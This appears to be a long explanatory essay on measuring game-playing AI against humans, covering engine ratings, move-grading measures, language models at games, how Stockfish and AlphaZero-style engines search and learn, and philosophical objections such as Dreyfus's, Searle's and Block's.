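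The match also had an interruption in one of the slow games, when the organisers let Tang take back a mouse slip. The takeback crashed the software and cost Leela about 15 seconds. Lichess concluded only that Leela had reached grandmaster level and had most likely surpassed it. That claim was suitably limited, because Tang was not among the very best players in the world.

### Ratings from separate pools

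Engines now get their ratings from games against other engines. Volunteers run one widely cited set of lists, the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL). *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that on 19 April 2026 CCRL rated the engines Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444 in games with 15 minutes for every 40 moves. FIDE rated Carlsen at 2840 in May 2026, according to *Sindarov Rises To No. 5, Erdogmus Becomes Youngest-Ever 2700* (2026), and at 2823 in August, according to ChessTV's *World ranking* (2026). His rating peaked at 2882 in 2014.

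People often compare Carlsen's peak rating of 2882 with an engine rating of about 3700. For this 818-point gap, the Elo formula gives the engine an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−818/400)), or about 0.991 points per game. The 2026 ratings, 3652 for the engine and 2823 for Carlsen, give 0.992. With either pair of ratings, Carlsen's expected score over 100 games is slightly less than one point.

That figure depends heavily on draws. A person who scores one point in 100 games against an engine has probably drawn two games rather than won one, since a win is much harder to get. The next table shows the rating gap implied by each number of draws, assuming the person never wins.

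| Draws in 100 games | Engine's score | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.90 | 382 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 511 |
| 5 | 0.975 | 636 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 798 |
| 1 | 0.995 | 920 |
| 0 | 1.00 | No finite value |

If two players never beat an engine, but one draws one game in ten and the other one in fifty, the first is almost 300 rating points closer to the engine. To tell these cases apart, a top player would have to play hundreds of serious games against a current engine, which nobody has done.

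Draws also shrink the rating gaps between engines. In *Diary STC rating list*, the chess programmer Ed Schröder reports 27,000 games that a January 2026 version of Stockfish played against other engines. It won 8,937, drew 16,705 and lost 1,358, or more than six wins for each loss. But because 62 per cent of the games were draws, it scored only 64 per cent, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 points. Without the draws, the lead would be about 327 points. A 100-point lead between engines can therefore mean that the weaker one rarely wins, whereas a club player rated 100 points below an opponent wins fairly often.

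Engines and humans also play each other too rarely to put their ratings on a common scale. Ratings are only relative, so games between engines cannot show where 3700 would fall on FIDE's scale. If the engine scale were 300 points too high, the gap to Carlsen's peak would be 518 points and the engine's expected score 0.952, while if it were 300 points too low, the gap would be 1,118 points and the expected score 0.998. Grandmasters who play engines now usually do so at odds, meaning that the engine starts without one or more pieces, so these games do not measure the gap on equal terms.

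Each engine rating list also has its own baseline. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 in Fischer random chess, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns, and at 3829 in Chess324, another variant with shuffled pieces. Each rating is relative to the other engines on its list, so the higher number doesn't mean that Stockfish plays Fischer random chess better. Banks, one of the testers, strongly advises readers to consult other lists as well.

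An engine's rating also depends on the hardware it runs on. CCRL adjusts its time limits to the speed of one reference processor, but this does not ensure a fair comparison between different kinds of engine, such as Stockfish, which runs on an ordinary processor, and Leela, which works best with a graphics card. Schröder (2026), in *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, agreed with another forum member that no configuration is fair to both.

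These problems make the size of the engines' lead uncertain, but they cast much less doubt on whether engines are ahead. Engines were already beating top-ten players twenty years ago, and current engines easily beat the engines of that time. These results are good evidence that Stockfish is better than any person, but they are not precise enough to give an expected score to three decimal places.

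### Grading moves with an engine

Analysts can also compare players who have never met by using an engine to grade their moves. The usual measure is *average centipawn loss*. A centipawn is one hundredth of a pawn. For each move, the analyst subtracts the engine's evaluation after the player's move from its evaluation after the move it prefers. If the preferred move leads to +0.50 and the player's move to +0.30, the loss is 20 centipawns. The player's score is the average loss over one or more games, and a lower score means play closer to the engine's.

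The same loss can matter a great deal or hardly at all. Giving away a pawn in a level position may decide the game, while a player who is ten pawns ahead can afford it. Chess sites therefore convert evaluations into winning chances before they calculate an *accuracy* score. For an evaluation of *c* centipawns, Lichess uses

winning chance in per cent = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c))

A player's win percentage is 50 per cent in a level position and 41 per cent when one pawn down, so losing a pawn from a level position lowers it by 9 percentage points. When a lead shrinks from ten pawns to nine, it falls by only 1 point, from 97.5 to 96.5 per cent.

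Both measures still depend on the kind of game as well as the player. A grandmaster who repeats a familiar opening and soon agrees to a draw may lose almost nothing. The same grandmaster may play just as well against an opponent who creates difficult problems on every move, yet lose much more.

Using these measures to compare people with engines is also circular. A player who always chose the grading engine's preferred move would have a loss of zero, so an engine grading itself under the same conditions gets a perfect result whatever errors it makes. A player who saw further than the grader would lose marks for better moves that the grader missed. In 2006 the computer scientists Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko used the program Crafty to grade the world champions, and José Raúl Capablanca scored best. Critics objected that Crafty was weaker than some of the champions. Guid and Bratko replied with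 further tests, in which the ranking stayed much the same.

The objection is much weaker when the grader is far stronger than everyone it grades. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) used Stockfish this way in *Game Arena* to study chess between *language models*, the text-trained programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They converted its evaluations into winning chances and averaged them over many games. The models were roughly level in the opening, but the gaps between them grew in the middle of the game, where memorised openings no longer helped.

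An analyst can compare Stockfish and people against an independent standard only near the end of a game. Endgame tables list the exact result of every position with up to seven pieces, so the analyst can count outright mistakes without trusting any engine's judgement. But Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) note in *Schedule, Rank, Profile* that these tables do not cover play in general.

### Speed, vision and the choice of human

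Fast hands can win a battle in a real-time video game, but they give little advantage in turn-based games such as chess and Go unless time is short. DeepMind's AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, in which each player commands an army and sees only the parts of the map near their own units. In December 2018 it beat two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, 5–0 each. Those versions received information about everything visible across the map at once, whereas a person has to move a camera around it. They averaged fewer actions per minute than the professionals, but every action was precise, and in battles they could issue commands much faster than a person with a mouse. In January 2019 Komincz won a live game against a version that had to use a camera.

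DeepMind then limited a later version of AlphaStar to a camera view and at most 22 actions in any five seconds. Under those limits, it reached the game's Grandmaster league and ranked above 99.8 per cent of rated players. *AI Finds A Way* lists AlphaStar as an example of superhuman performance as measured against top professionals. The earlier 5–0 scores fit that description, but the later ranking does not, because some players may still be better.

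In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0 at Dota 2, a game between two teams of five. It reacted in about a fifth of a second, close to a person's reaction time, but it received the state of the game as numbers instead of reading it from a screen. The match also used a restricted set of characters. The program was opened to the public soon afterwards and won more than 99 per cent of over 7,000 games, despite the weaknesses that Chollet noted.

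Whether a program's speed should be limited depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that the program wins at StarCraft II, fast and accurate control ought to count because it is part of the game. If the claim is that it has better strategy, the organisers need to limit its speed, because fast control may make up for poor strategy. In chess, nobody requires Stockfish to examine positions at a human pace. People call it superhuman because of its results, regardless of how much of its advantage comes from speed.

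Many of the old Atari video games have no opponent, so researchers compare scores. They usually subtract what random play would achieve:

normalised score = (program's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

A normalised score of 1, or 100 per cent, means that the program did as well as the human. In 2015 DeepMind compared a program called the deep Q-network with a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours. At Breakout, a game of knocking out bricks with a ball, random play scored 1.7, the tester 31.8 and the program 401.2. The program therefore beat random play by 399.5 points and the tester beat it by 30.1, which gives the program a normalised score of 1,327 per cent. The record score for a person at Breakout is 864, which is 862.3 points above random play. Measured against the record holder instead of the tester, the program's normalised score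 is 46 per cent. Only this second comparison bears on whether the program was superhuman, because it uses the best human player's score.

### Language models at games

Unlike these programs, language models were not built for any one game. Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a company that runs data-science competitions, compare them at games on a platform called Game Arena. In the chess tests that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues describe, each pair of models plays 40 games, and each model plays White in half of them. A model receives the position and the earlier moves as text, but no list of legal moves. If it proposes an illegal move, it may try three more times without being told what was wrong, and it loses the game if all three attempts fail.

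Among models available in February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the strongest at chess, 1325 points above the weakest, DeepSeek V3.2. The best models needed less than one retry per five games. The weakest often needed more than ten in one game, typically in complicated later positions, and one common mistake was leaving their own king in check. A chess engine never makes illegal moves like this because its programmers build in the rules.

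The same models also played two-player no-limit hold'em, 20,000 hands per pair. To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers dealt every sequence of cards twice and swapped the players' hands the second time. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 won the most, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview, first at chess, came eighth of ten and lost money overall. It folded too often, which gives up many small pots.

Plomecka and colleagues later extended the tests to 39 models and ten games. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest chess rating, 1648, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 1437, which gives Gemini an expected score of about 0.77 in a game between them. Gemini 4 Carbon also led at checkers and in the combined ranking, but it came last of the 39 models at another board game. Language models cover far more domains than a chess engine, but their strength varies greatly from game to game.

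Plomecka and colleagues set the weakest model's chess rating at zero, so a rating of 1648 means only 1648 points above that model. The figures can't be read as human ratings, even though they look like those of ordinary club players. No people took part, so the tables alone don't show whether any of the models plays better than people.

*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) roughly compares language models with human players using Lichess ratings. Each model played 32 games against eight engines with known Lichess ratings. Among the general-purpose models, Sol rated below about 2100 and Gemini below about 2250. Queen, a model trained specially for chess, rose from 1782 to 2697 after seven rounds of training, which is still below the median grandmaster's 2822. Lichess ratings cannot be compared directly with FIDE ratings. Carlsen's FIDE rating is 2823, almost the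 same as the median grandmaster's Lichess rating, although he is far stronger than the median grandmaster.

These results will quickly become outdated. In April 2026, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reported that no known language model had reached competition-level chess by reasoning in words, but Queen's rating six months later puts that in doubt. As of October 2026, the evidence suggests that general-purpose language models play chess better than most people but much worse than the best players.

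### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of the harness

Chess is a poor test of learning for such models because their training data contain huge numbers of chess games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small, unfamiliar games designed to avoid this problem. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released the set in March 2026. Its design follows his view that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires skills. People can solve all of the games. The best score by a leading AI model at release was 0.50 per cent, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July.

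On 3 September the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The scores differ because of the *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test and manages what information the model receives from one step to the next. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing that information.

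The foundation treats 62.7 per cent as the figure to compare with other models. The higher score is also informative, because people who use Astra may have those features too, but it measures the model and OpenAI's software together. The choice of harness changed the score by 37 percentage points on a single day, more than the 32.5-point gap between Astra's Standard score and Claude Opus 5's score six weeks earlier.

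## How a game engine chooses its moves

A chess engine's results depend on both evaluation and search, just as a language model's results depend on both the model and its harness. The search decides which continuations to examine and uses the evaluations of the resulting positions to choose a move. Plaat traces this arrangement to a 1952 paper by the mathematician Alan Turing, and the best engines still use it, in two main designs. Stockfish examines an enormous number of positions and evaluates each one with little computation. AlphaZero and its successors examine far fewer positions but evaluate each with a much larger *neural network*, a program whose numerical settings, or *parameters*, come from training.

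### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

A chess engine cannot follow every line to the end of the game, so it stops after some number of moves and evaluates the positions there. *Minimax* is a rule for choosing a move from those evaluations. Suppose White has two moves and Black has two replies to each. The engine evaluates the four resulting positions in pawns, with positive numbers favoring White.

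| White's move | After Black's first reply | After Black's second reply | Value of White's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +1 | +1 |
| B | −2 | +5 | −2 |

Black will choose the reply that is worse for White, so A is worth +1 and B is worth −2. White should play A, even though the best of the four positions comes after B. In a deeper tree, the engine works back from the end positions in the same way, taking the lowest value wherever Black moves and the highest wherever White moves. Minimax therefore assumes that the opponent finds the best reply, and an engine may do better against weaker players by relaxing that assumption.

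The engine did not need all four evaluations. Once it has calculated that A is worth +1 and that Black can answer B with a position worth −2, the second reply to B cannot change its choice. If that reply is better for White, Black will avoid it, and if it is worse, White has even less reason to play B. *Alpha-beta pruning* skips such replies and everything that could follow them, but still gives the same result as full minimax.

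The saving can be huge. If every position offers 35 moves, a search four moves deep (two by each side) has 35 × 35 × 35 × 35 = 1,500,625 end positions. Alpha-beta saves the most when the engine happens to examine the best move first in every position. It then has only two things to establish:

- White can get at least a certain value. This takes one good White move at each turn and all 35 Black replies, or 1 × 35 × 1 × 35 = 1,225 end positions.
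- White cannot get more. This takes all 35 White moves and one good Black reply to each, which is another 1,225.

One position belongs to both sets, so the total is 2,449, about one six-hundredth of the full number. With this saving, a search eight moves deep has about 3 million end positions, only twice as many as a full search four moves deep.

An engine can often guess the best move in advance, though it cannot be sure. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how Stockfish searched at the time. Stockfish used a shallow search to order the moves for a deeper one, and it stored its results to reuse when a different order of moves led to the same position. It also kept searching until a series of captures was over, because counting the pieces partway through can give a badly wrong answer, as when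 a queen has just taken a pawn and the opponent can take the queen.

Stockfish also takes riskier shortcuts that, unlike alpha-beta, can make it overlook the right move for a while. For example, it searches the moves near the end of its ordered list less deeply. In *Chess AI*, Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021) tested Stockfish 14 on Plaskett's Puzzle, a composed endgame. Of the players who saw the puzzle at a 1987 tournament, only Mikhail Tal, a former world champion, solved it. White wins by giving up a knight when already behind in material, and an engine is likely to put such a move near the end of its list. In a corrected version of the puzzle, Stockfish took 24 minutes to find the forced checkmate. By then its reported search depth was 37 moves, counting each side's moves separately, although the checkmate takes only 30.

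### The small network in Stockfish

Until 2020, Stockfish evaluated positions with a formula that people had written. It measured features such as material, king safety and pawn structure, multiplied each by a weight, and added up the results. People chose the features, and they set the weights partly by hand and partly with automatic tuning.

Stockfish 12 added a small neural network of a type called NNUE, which the programmer Yu Nasu had invented for shogi. Its inputs record facts such as whether a king stands on a particular square while a certain piece stands on another. A single move changes few of these inputs, so the engine can update its previous calculation instead of starting again. According to Maharaj and colleagues, the developers trained the network to predict the result that the old handwritten formula would give after a search of moderate depth. A quick evaluation therefore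 included some of what the engine would otherwise have had to search for. The network took about twice as long to run as the old formula, but its evaluations were much better. Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* reports that the new version gained about 130 rating points as a result. In 2024 the Stockfish team removed the handwritten formula altogether.

### Policy, value and selective search

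AlphaZero's network takes a position and produces two outputs. The *policy* gives each legal move a probability, as a first guess about which moves deserve attention. The *value* estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, with 0 for a draw.

The search consists of many *simulations*. Each one starts from the current position and follows a line of play until it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates it, and the program adds the new value to the running average of every move along the line, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves. In each position on the way, the program follows the move with the highest total of

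Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

This is the form in which Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, a paper on predicting human moves, gives the rule. The symbols mean:

- Q is the average value that earlier simulations found after this move.
- P is the probability that the policy gives to the move.
- N is the number of earlier simulations that chose any move from this position.
- n is the number that chose this particular move.
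- c sets how much weight the second part of the formula has compared with Q.

The first part favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that the policy recommends but the search has rarely tried. This part shrinks as n grows. Suppose there are two moves, c is 1, and 64 simulations have passed through the position, so √N is 8.

| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| Average value, Q | 0.30 | 0.10 |
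| Policy probability, P | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Earlier simulations, n | 59 | 5 |
| Second part of the formula | 0.75 × 8 / 60 = 0.10 | 0.25 × 8 / 6 = 0.33 |
| Total | 0.40 | 0.43 |

The next simulation follows B because the search has hardly examined it, even though A has the better average and the higher probability. If this simulation returns −0.5, B's average falls to 0 and its total to 0.29, so the search goes back to A. If it returns +0.7, B's average rises to 0.20 and its total to 0.49, so the search continues with B. When time is up, AlphaZero plays the move it simulated most often.

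Averaging can substitute for minimax, even though a single strong reply can refute a move, because the simulations concentrate on the best replies as they accumulate and these come to dominate the average. Silver and colleagues also suggest that averaging suits a neural network because errors in its evaluations partly cancel. Minimax instead passes on the highest or lowest evaluation, which may be the one with the largest error.

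In 2017 AlphaZero beat Stockfish 8 in a 100-game chess match, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, a lead of about 100 rating points. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second, against Stockfish's 70 million. The result showed that an engine could play at the highest level while examining almost a thousand times fewer positions. The engines ran on different kinds of hardware, with a fixed minute for each move, so the match does not show how much of the lead came from AlphaZero's design.

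Such a selective search depends on good guidance from the network. DeepMind did not release AlphaZero, but volunteers rebuilt it as Leela Chess Zero, and Maharaj and colleagues also gave Leela the corrected version of Plaskett's Puzzle. Leela examined 60 million positions without finding the checkmate. Its policy gave a tempting capture about twice the probability of the winning first move (15.8 per cent against 7.4 per cent), but 92.5 per cent of the positions came after the capture and only 7.4 per cent after the winning move. The difference grew because the winning line looks bad until the checkmate appears, which kept its average value low. Once the researchers played the first move for it, Leela found the rest after 5.5 million positions, whereas Stockfish needed about 500 million from the same point.

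### Learning by self-play

AlphaZero's parameters start at random, so at first its policy and value are worthless. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The program plays games against itself, with 800 simulations for each move.
2. For every position, it records what share of the simulations went to each move and who eventually won.
3. Training adjusts the parameters so that the value moves closer to the actual result and the policy moves closer to the recorded shares.
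4. The adjusted network plays the next games.

The quantity that training reduces, apart from a small penalty on large parameters, is

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is the result of the game and v is the network's value. For each move, π is its share of the simulations and p is its policy probability, and Σ sums over the moves. If the network gave a position a value of 0.2 and the player won, the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. Raising the value to 0.6 would reduce it to 0.16. If the search split its simulations 90 to 10 between two moves and the policy had given them 60 and 40 per cent, the second term is 0.55. It reaches its minimum of 0.33 when the policy also gives them 90 and 10 per cent.

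The loop works because the search usually chooses better moves than the policy alone would. Training teaches the policy to imitate the search, so the next search begins with better guesses and can improve on them again. Random noise in the policy makes the program try moves it would otherwise neglect. Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned from self-play in the 1950s, but AlphaZero combined self-play with a large network and a search that did not depend on expert knowledge of the game.

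AlphaZero still relied on people for a great deal. Silver and colleagues gave it the complete rules, which it used to generate legal moves and score finished games. They chose how to represent the board, the structure of the network, the search method and the quantity that training would minimise. They also provided 5,000 specialised chips to play the training games and 64 more to train the network. They gave it no human games, opening moves or piece values. AlphaZero developed its own way to evaluate positions through training, and during self-play it rediscovered each of the 12 most popular human openings.

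Self-play also relies on the rules giving an exact result for every game. Scoring a game takes very little computation, so the program could play 44 million games of chess and learn from all of them without a human judge. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many.

Silver and colleagues used the same method for shogi and Go, but started each game from a new random network.

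| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Opponent | Wins, draws and losses in 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish 8 | 28, 72, 0 |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90, 2, 8 |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | An earlier version, AlphaGo Zero | 60, 0, 40 |

The name AlphaZero covers three separate players. None of them used what another had learned, and the chess network could not output a Go move, because its policy has 4,672 outputs, all for chess moves, while the Go network's has 362 for Go moves. The training method worked in several domains, but each program it produced was narrow, so the results are evidence for a general way of learning board games and not for transfer between them.

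### Play without search

Removing the search shows how much of an engine's skill is in its network. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested AlphaZero and an older Leela network without search. A program that uses only the policy plays the move to which the policy assigns the highest probability. One that uses only the value output evaluates the position after each legal move and picks the best, so it looks only one move ahead. The programs' ratings come from a tournament between them.

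| Engine | Policy only | Value only | With 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search adds 478 Elo points to AlphaZero's value network and 440 to Leela's. At those gaps, the version without search would score about six or seven points in 100 games against the full engine. But Leela's value network alone came within 52 Elo points of AlphaZero with search, so a better network can replace a lot of search.

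Ruoss and colleagues also trained a network to play without search. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and used Stockfish 16 to estimate the winning chances after every legal move in each position, which produced 15.3 billion estimates. They then trained a *transformer*, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict these estimates. The largest version, with 270 million parameters, played the move with the highest predicted winning chances and reached a Lichess rating of 2895 in fast games against people, which the researchers call grandmaster level. It could not have relied on memory alone, because almost every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data.

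Against other programs, the same network's rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, that bots may exploit its occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that people often resign lost positions while bots play on. Playing on could help the bots because the network was bad at finishing games. When several moves had winning chances close to 100 per cent, it might switch between plans and never deliver checkmate. The researchers had to use Stockfish to choose a move in such positions, so the network did not play entirely without search. All its training data also came from Stockfish's search, and in the tournament it was still 412 points weaker than the version of Stockfish that had produced the data.

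Later networks did better. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a transformer that Leela's developers designed specifically for chess. In one difficult position, it found the only drawing move and correctly evaluated the resulting position as a fortress. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that such networks outplay their own similarly sized transformer while using less computation.

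Search also helps predict the strongest human players' moves. Carlson added the results of a Stockfish search to Maia-3, a network that predicts human moves without searching. In fast games by people rated above 3000 on Lichess, this raised the share of correct predictions from 60.1 to 66.1 per cent. The improvement was greatest where Maia-3's top prediction had a tactical flaw and the human player avoided that move, which suggests that these players were calculating as well as recognising familiar patterns.

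### Both designs in 2026

Stockfish is still a stronger chess engine than Leela. On the fastest hardware, version 18 can examine more than 500 million positions per second, according to the Stockfish team, and version 19, released in September 2026, gained up to 44 more rating points. In the 2025 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, Stockfish beat Leela with 36 wins, 43 draws and 21 losses, a lead of about 50 rating points. Leela missed the 2026 final, in which Stockfish beat Reckless, a relative newcomer, by 59 to 41, as Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports.

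Leela Chess Zero's developers have kept AlphaZero's policy, value and guided search but replaced its network with a transformer, which can relate any two squares directly. AlphaZero's network passed information between neighbouring squares, one step at a time. Leela's *Transformer Progress* (2024) explains that this made it poor at recognising threats between distant pieces, such as a queen and a rook lined up one behind the other.

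In Go, no engine of Stockfish's type has seriously rivaled those that use guided search. Plaat recalls that minimax never worked well in the game, and that programs improved sharply after 2006, when researchers began to sample lines of play instead. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, combines a policy and value network with the same kind of search as AlphaZero. Carlson notes that KataGo can also mix in a network trained on human games, which makes its superhuman play look more human.

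The two chess designs have also grown closer, because Stockfish now learns from Leela. The Stockfish team trained version 18's network on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela, and for version 19 it used a strong Leela network to re-evaluate hundreds of billions of training positions. People still write and test Stockfish's search rules, but much of its evaluation of positions now comes from Leela, which is based on AlphaZero's method.

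## The objection that engines win by tricks and do not understand

Engines choose moves by comparing numbers, while chess masters talk about plans, weaknesses and the purpose of a move. For sixty years, critics of AI have concluded from this contrast that engines win by tricks and do not understand the game. But they disagree about what engines lack, and few of them expected engines to lose.

### Zeroing in and counting out

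In the 1960s the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, recruited the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to evaluate the AI research of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. According to Brey (2001), RAND released his hostile report over Newell and Simon's objections. Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) replied that a program by Newell, Simon and a colleague had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960, and that no program could yet play even amateur chess.

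Dreyfus's main argument starts from a record of a chess player thinking aloud. The player notices that an enemy rook has no defender, and only then works out how to win it by pushing a pawn, driving back the bishop and giving check with the queen. Dreyfus called the calculation "counting out" and the noticing "zeroing in". He argued that people cannot zero in by counting, because they consider fewer than 100 positions before a move. He also did not believe that they count unconsciously, because a player who could run through thousands of possibilities that way would have no reason to switch to slow, conscious counting after noticing the rook. He thought that players are dimly aware of the whole board, and that this awareness makes some areas look promising. Computers could only count, so he expected them to do well where counting was enough and to fail at chess, where the possibilities multiply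 too fast.

Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, wrote a long and angry reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He argued that how chess feels to a person implies nothing about how a machine must play it, and accused Dreyfus of declaring procedures impossible because he could not imagine them. Dreyfus thought, for example, that a computer trying to define danger on a chessboard would loop endlessly, because the danger to one piece depends on the danger to others. Papert replied that programmers routinely define things in terms of themselves. The factorial of *n* is *n* times the factorial of *n* − 1, and the factorial of 0 is 1, so a program can work out the factorial of 3 as 3 × 2 × 1 × 1 and stop. Minimax has the same structure, since a position's value depends on the values of later positions until the search ends.

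Papert also checked Dreyfus's explanation of why computers could play checkers. Dreyfus had written that a program could explore all the possibilities in checkers up to twenty moves deep. With only five legal moves in each position, there would be 5^20, or about 95 trillion, lines of play. A computer that examined one every microsecond would need three years to choose a move. Checkers programs could not examine every possibility either, so Dreyfus had not found a difference in kind between checkers and chess.

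In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play a chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with his phrase about amateur chess. Dreyfus protested that it had misquoted him, because he had stated a fact about existing programs and made no prediction. He was right about that sentence. But his report also classed chess among the activities in which significant progress would require an entirely different kind of computer, and Greenblatt's program ran on an ordinary digital one.

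A later review on the forum LessWrong, *AI prediction case study 2*, credits Dreyfus with predicting that the optimism of 1965 would fade, and gives as an example that decent chess computers were still a long way off. Chess is a poor example, since Papert could already describe Greenblatt's program as playing creditable tournament chess. Dreyfus was right about Simon's deadline, which passed thirty years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. His account of human play has also lasted better than his account of computers. AlphaZero's policy, which runs on digital chips, picks out promising moves before the search examines any continuation, much like the zeroing in that Dreyfus described in human players.

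### Symbols without meaning

John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, readily conceded that machines would play better chess than people. In 1996 he told a New York Times reporter that this mattered no more than pocket calculators being better at arithmetic. The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a reprint of the article, gives his two reasons. He considered chess mathematically trivial because every position has a best move, and he argued that human intelligence requires consciousness, whereas Deep Blue does not worry about its next move. The first reason is weak, since a best move that nobody can compute does not help a player, so Searle's case depends on the second.

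Searle supplied the argument for this objection in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagines a person who knows no Chinese but answers written questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the symbols. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet the person understands none of them. Searle argues that a computer running a program has nothing that this person lacks, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

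In a 1999 review of a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, Searle adapted the example to chess. A man who has never learned the game receives symbols that, unknown to him, stand for chess positions. He uses a rule book to look up which symbols to hand back, and if the book is good enough, he wins. Searle thought Deep Blue was in the same situation. ImperialViolet's *Jon Searle I Married a Computer* (2002), a blog post about the review, quotes him asking what Deep Blue was thinking about and answering, "Certainly not about chess". The blogger objects that the man would gradually recognise patterns and might become quite good, and asks when he would really be playing chess. Searle could accept this, because a man who learns to see patterns is no longer just following the rule book.

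A more serious reply is that the man is only one part of the system. The process he carries out might understand chess even though he does not, just as a person can understand chess although no single brain cell does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still understand nothing. Defenders of the reply say that his brain would then be running two processes, only one of which would understand chess. Neither side can point to an observation that would convince the other.

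Kurzweil also complained, in a letter to The New York Review of Books, that Searle had misrepresented him. He said he had discussed Deep Blue to compare how people and machines approach chess, and had never offered it as evidence of superior machine intelligence. Simon, however, was willing to call what Deep Blue did thinking. He told a reporter who also interviewed Searle that thinking consists of recognition and selective search, and that Deep Blue did some of both because it discarded useless possibilities.

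If Searle's argument works, it applies equally to a program that loses every game and one that never loses, so it gives no reason to expect an engine to play badly.

### A machine that looks up every answer

In 1981 another philosopher, Ned Block, imagined a machine that converses by looking up its replies. Its designers have written down every sensible conversation of up to an hour. When a person types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and produces the next line. Block concluded that the machine has no intelligence of its own, although it behaves exactly as an intelligent person would, and that behaviour alone therefore cannot prove intelligence. Shannon's imaginary dictionary, which lists the right move for every chess position, works the same way.

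Nobody could build that dictionary. The computer scientist John Tromp generated random arrangements of pieces, checked what share were legal, and estimated that chess has about 4.8 × 10^44 legal positions, almost fifty times Shannon's estimate. At one byte per position, the dictionary would need more than 10^20 times the storage of all the world's computers.

Partial dictionaries do exist. American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (2012) reports that the checkers program Chinook used one in 1994 with 443,748,401,247 entries, covering every position with eight or fewer pieces. The ten-piece version that helped to solve checkers had about 90 times as many. In these endings Chinook really was Block's machine, and so is a chess engine when it consults a table of endings with up to seven pieces. An engine on a phone cannot store answers for the rest of the game, so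 it has to work out its moves by search, or by an evaluation that applies to a huge number of new positions.

These numbers show that actual engines don't win by looking up every answer. They don't refute Block, because his argument requires only that his machine be possible in principle.

### Bulldozers, alarm clocks and aeroplanes

The linguist Noam Chomsky complains instead that chess programs are boring. People usually quote him as saying that a program beating a grandmaster is about as interesting as a bulldozer winning at weightlifting, though the quotation site Quotewise has a front-end loader in place of the bulldozer. Mickey Z, in *IBM's Gambit Declined*, quotes his argument that computers are fast and grandmasters can spend years programming in answers to almost every problem anybody can think of, so the programs are worthless as simulations of human thought. Truthdig's *Noam Chomsky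 Is Sick of Hearing About the Robot Takeover (Video)* reports him as adding that this was obviously possible in 1950.

Chomsky is right that a program can win without resembling a human player. But he describes the program as if grandmasters had filled in its answers, which is close to Block's machine, and his description fails for the same reason. Deep Blue had grandmaster advisers but still had to calculate its moves in new positions, and AlphaZero learned without any human games.

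Kasparov wrote in 2010 that Deep Blue was intelligent only in the way that a programmable alarm clock is, but his first impression had been different. In his 1996 TIME essay *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, he described being stunned when Deep Blue sacrificed a pawn, because computers normally avoid giving up material. He later found out that the machine had calculated every possibility up to the point, six moves on, where it won the pawn back. He then no longer saw intelligence in the sacrifice, although the move was just as good.

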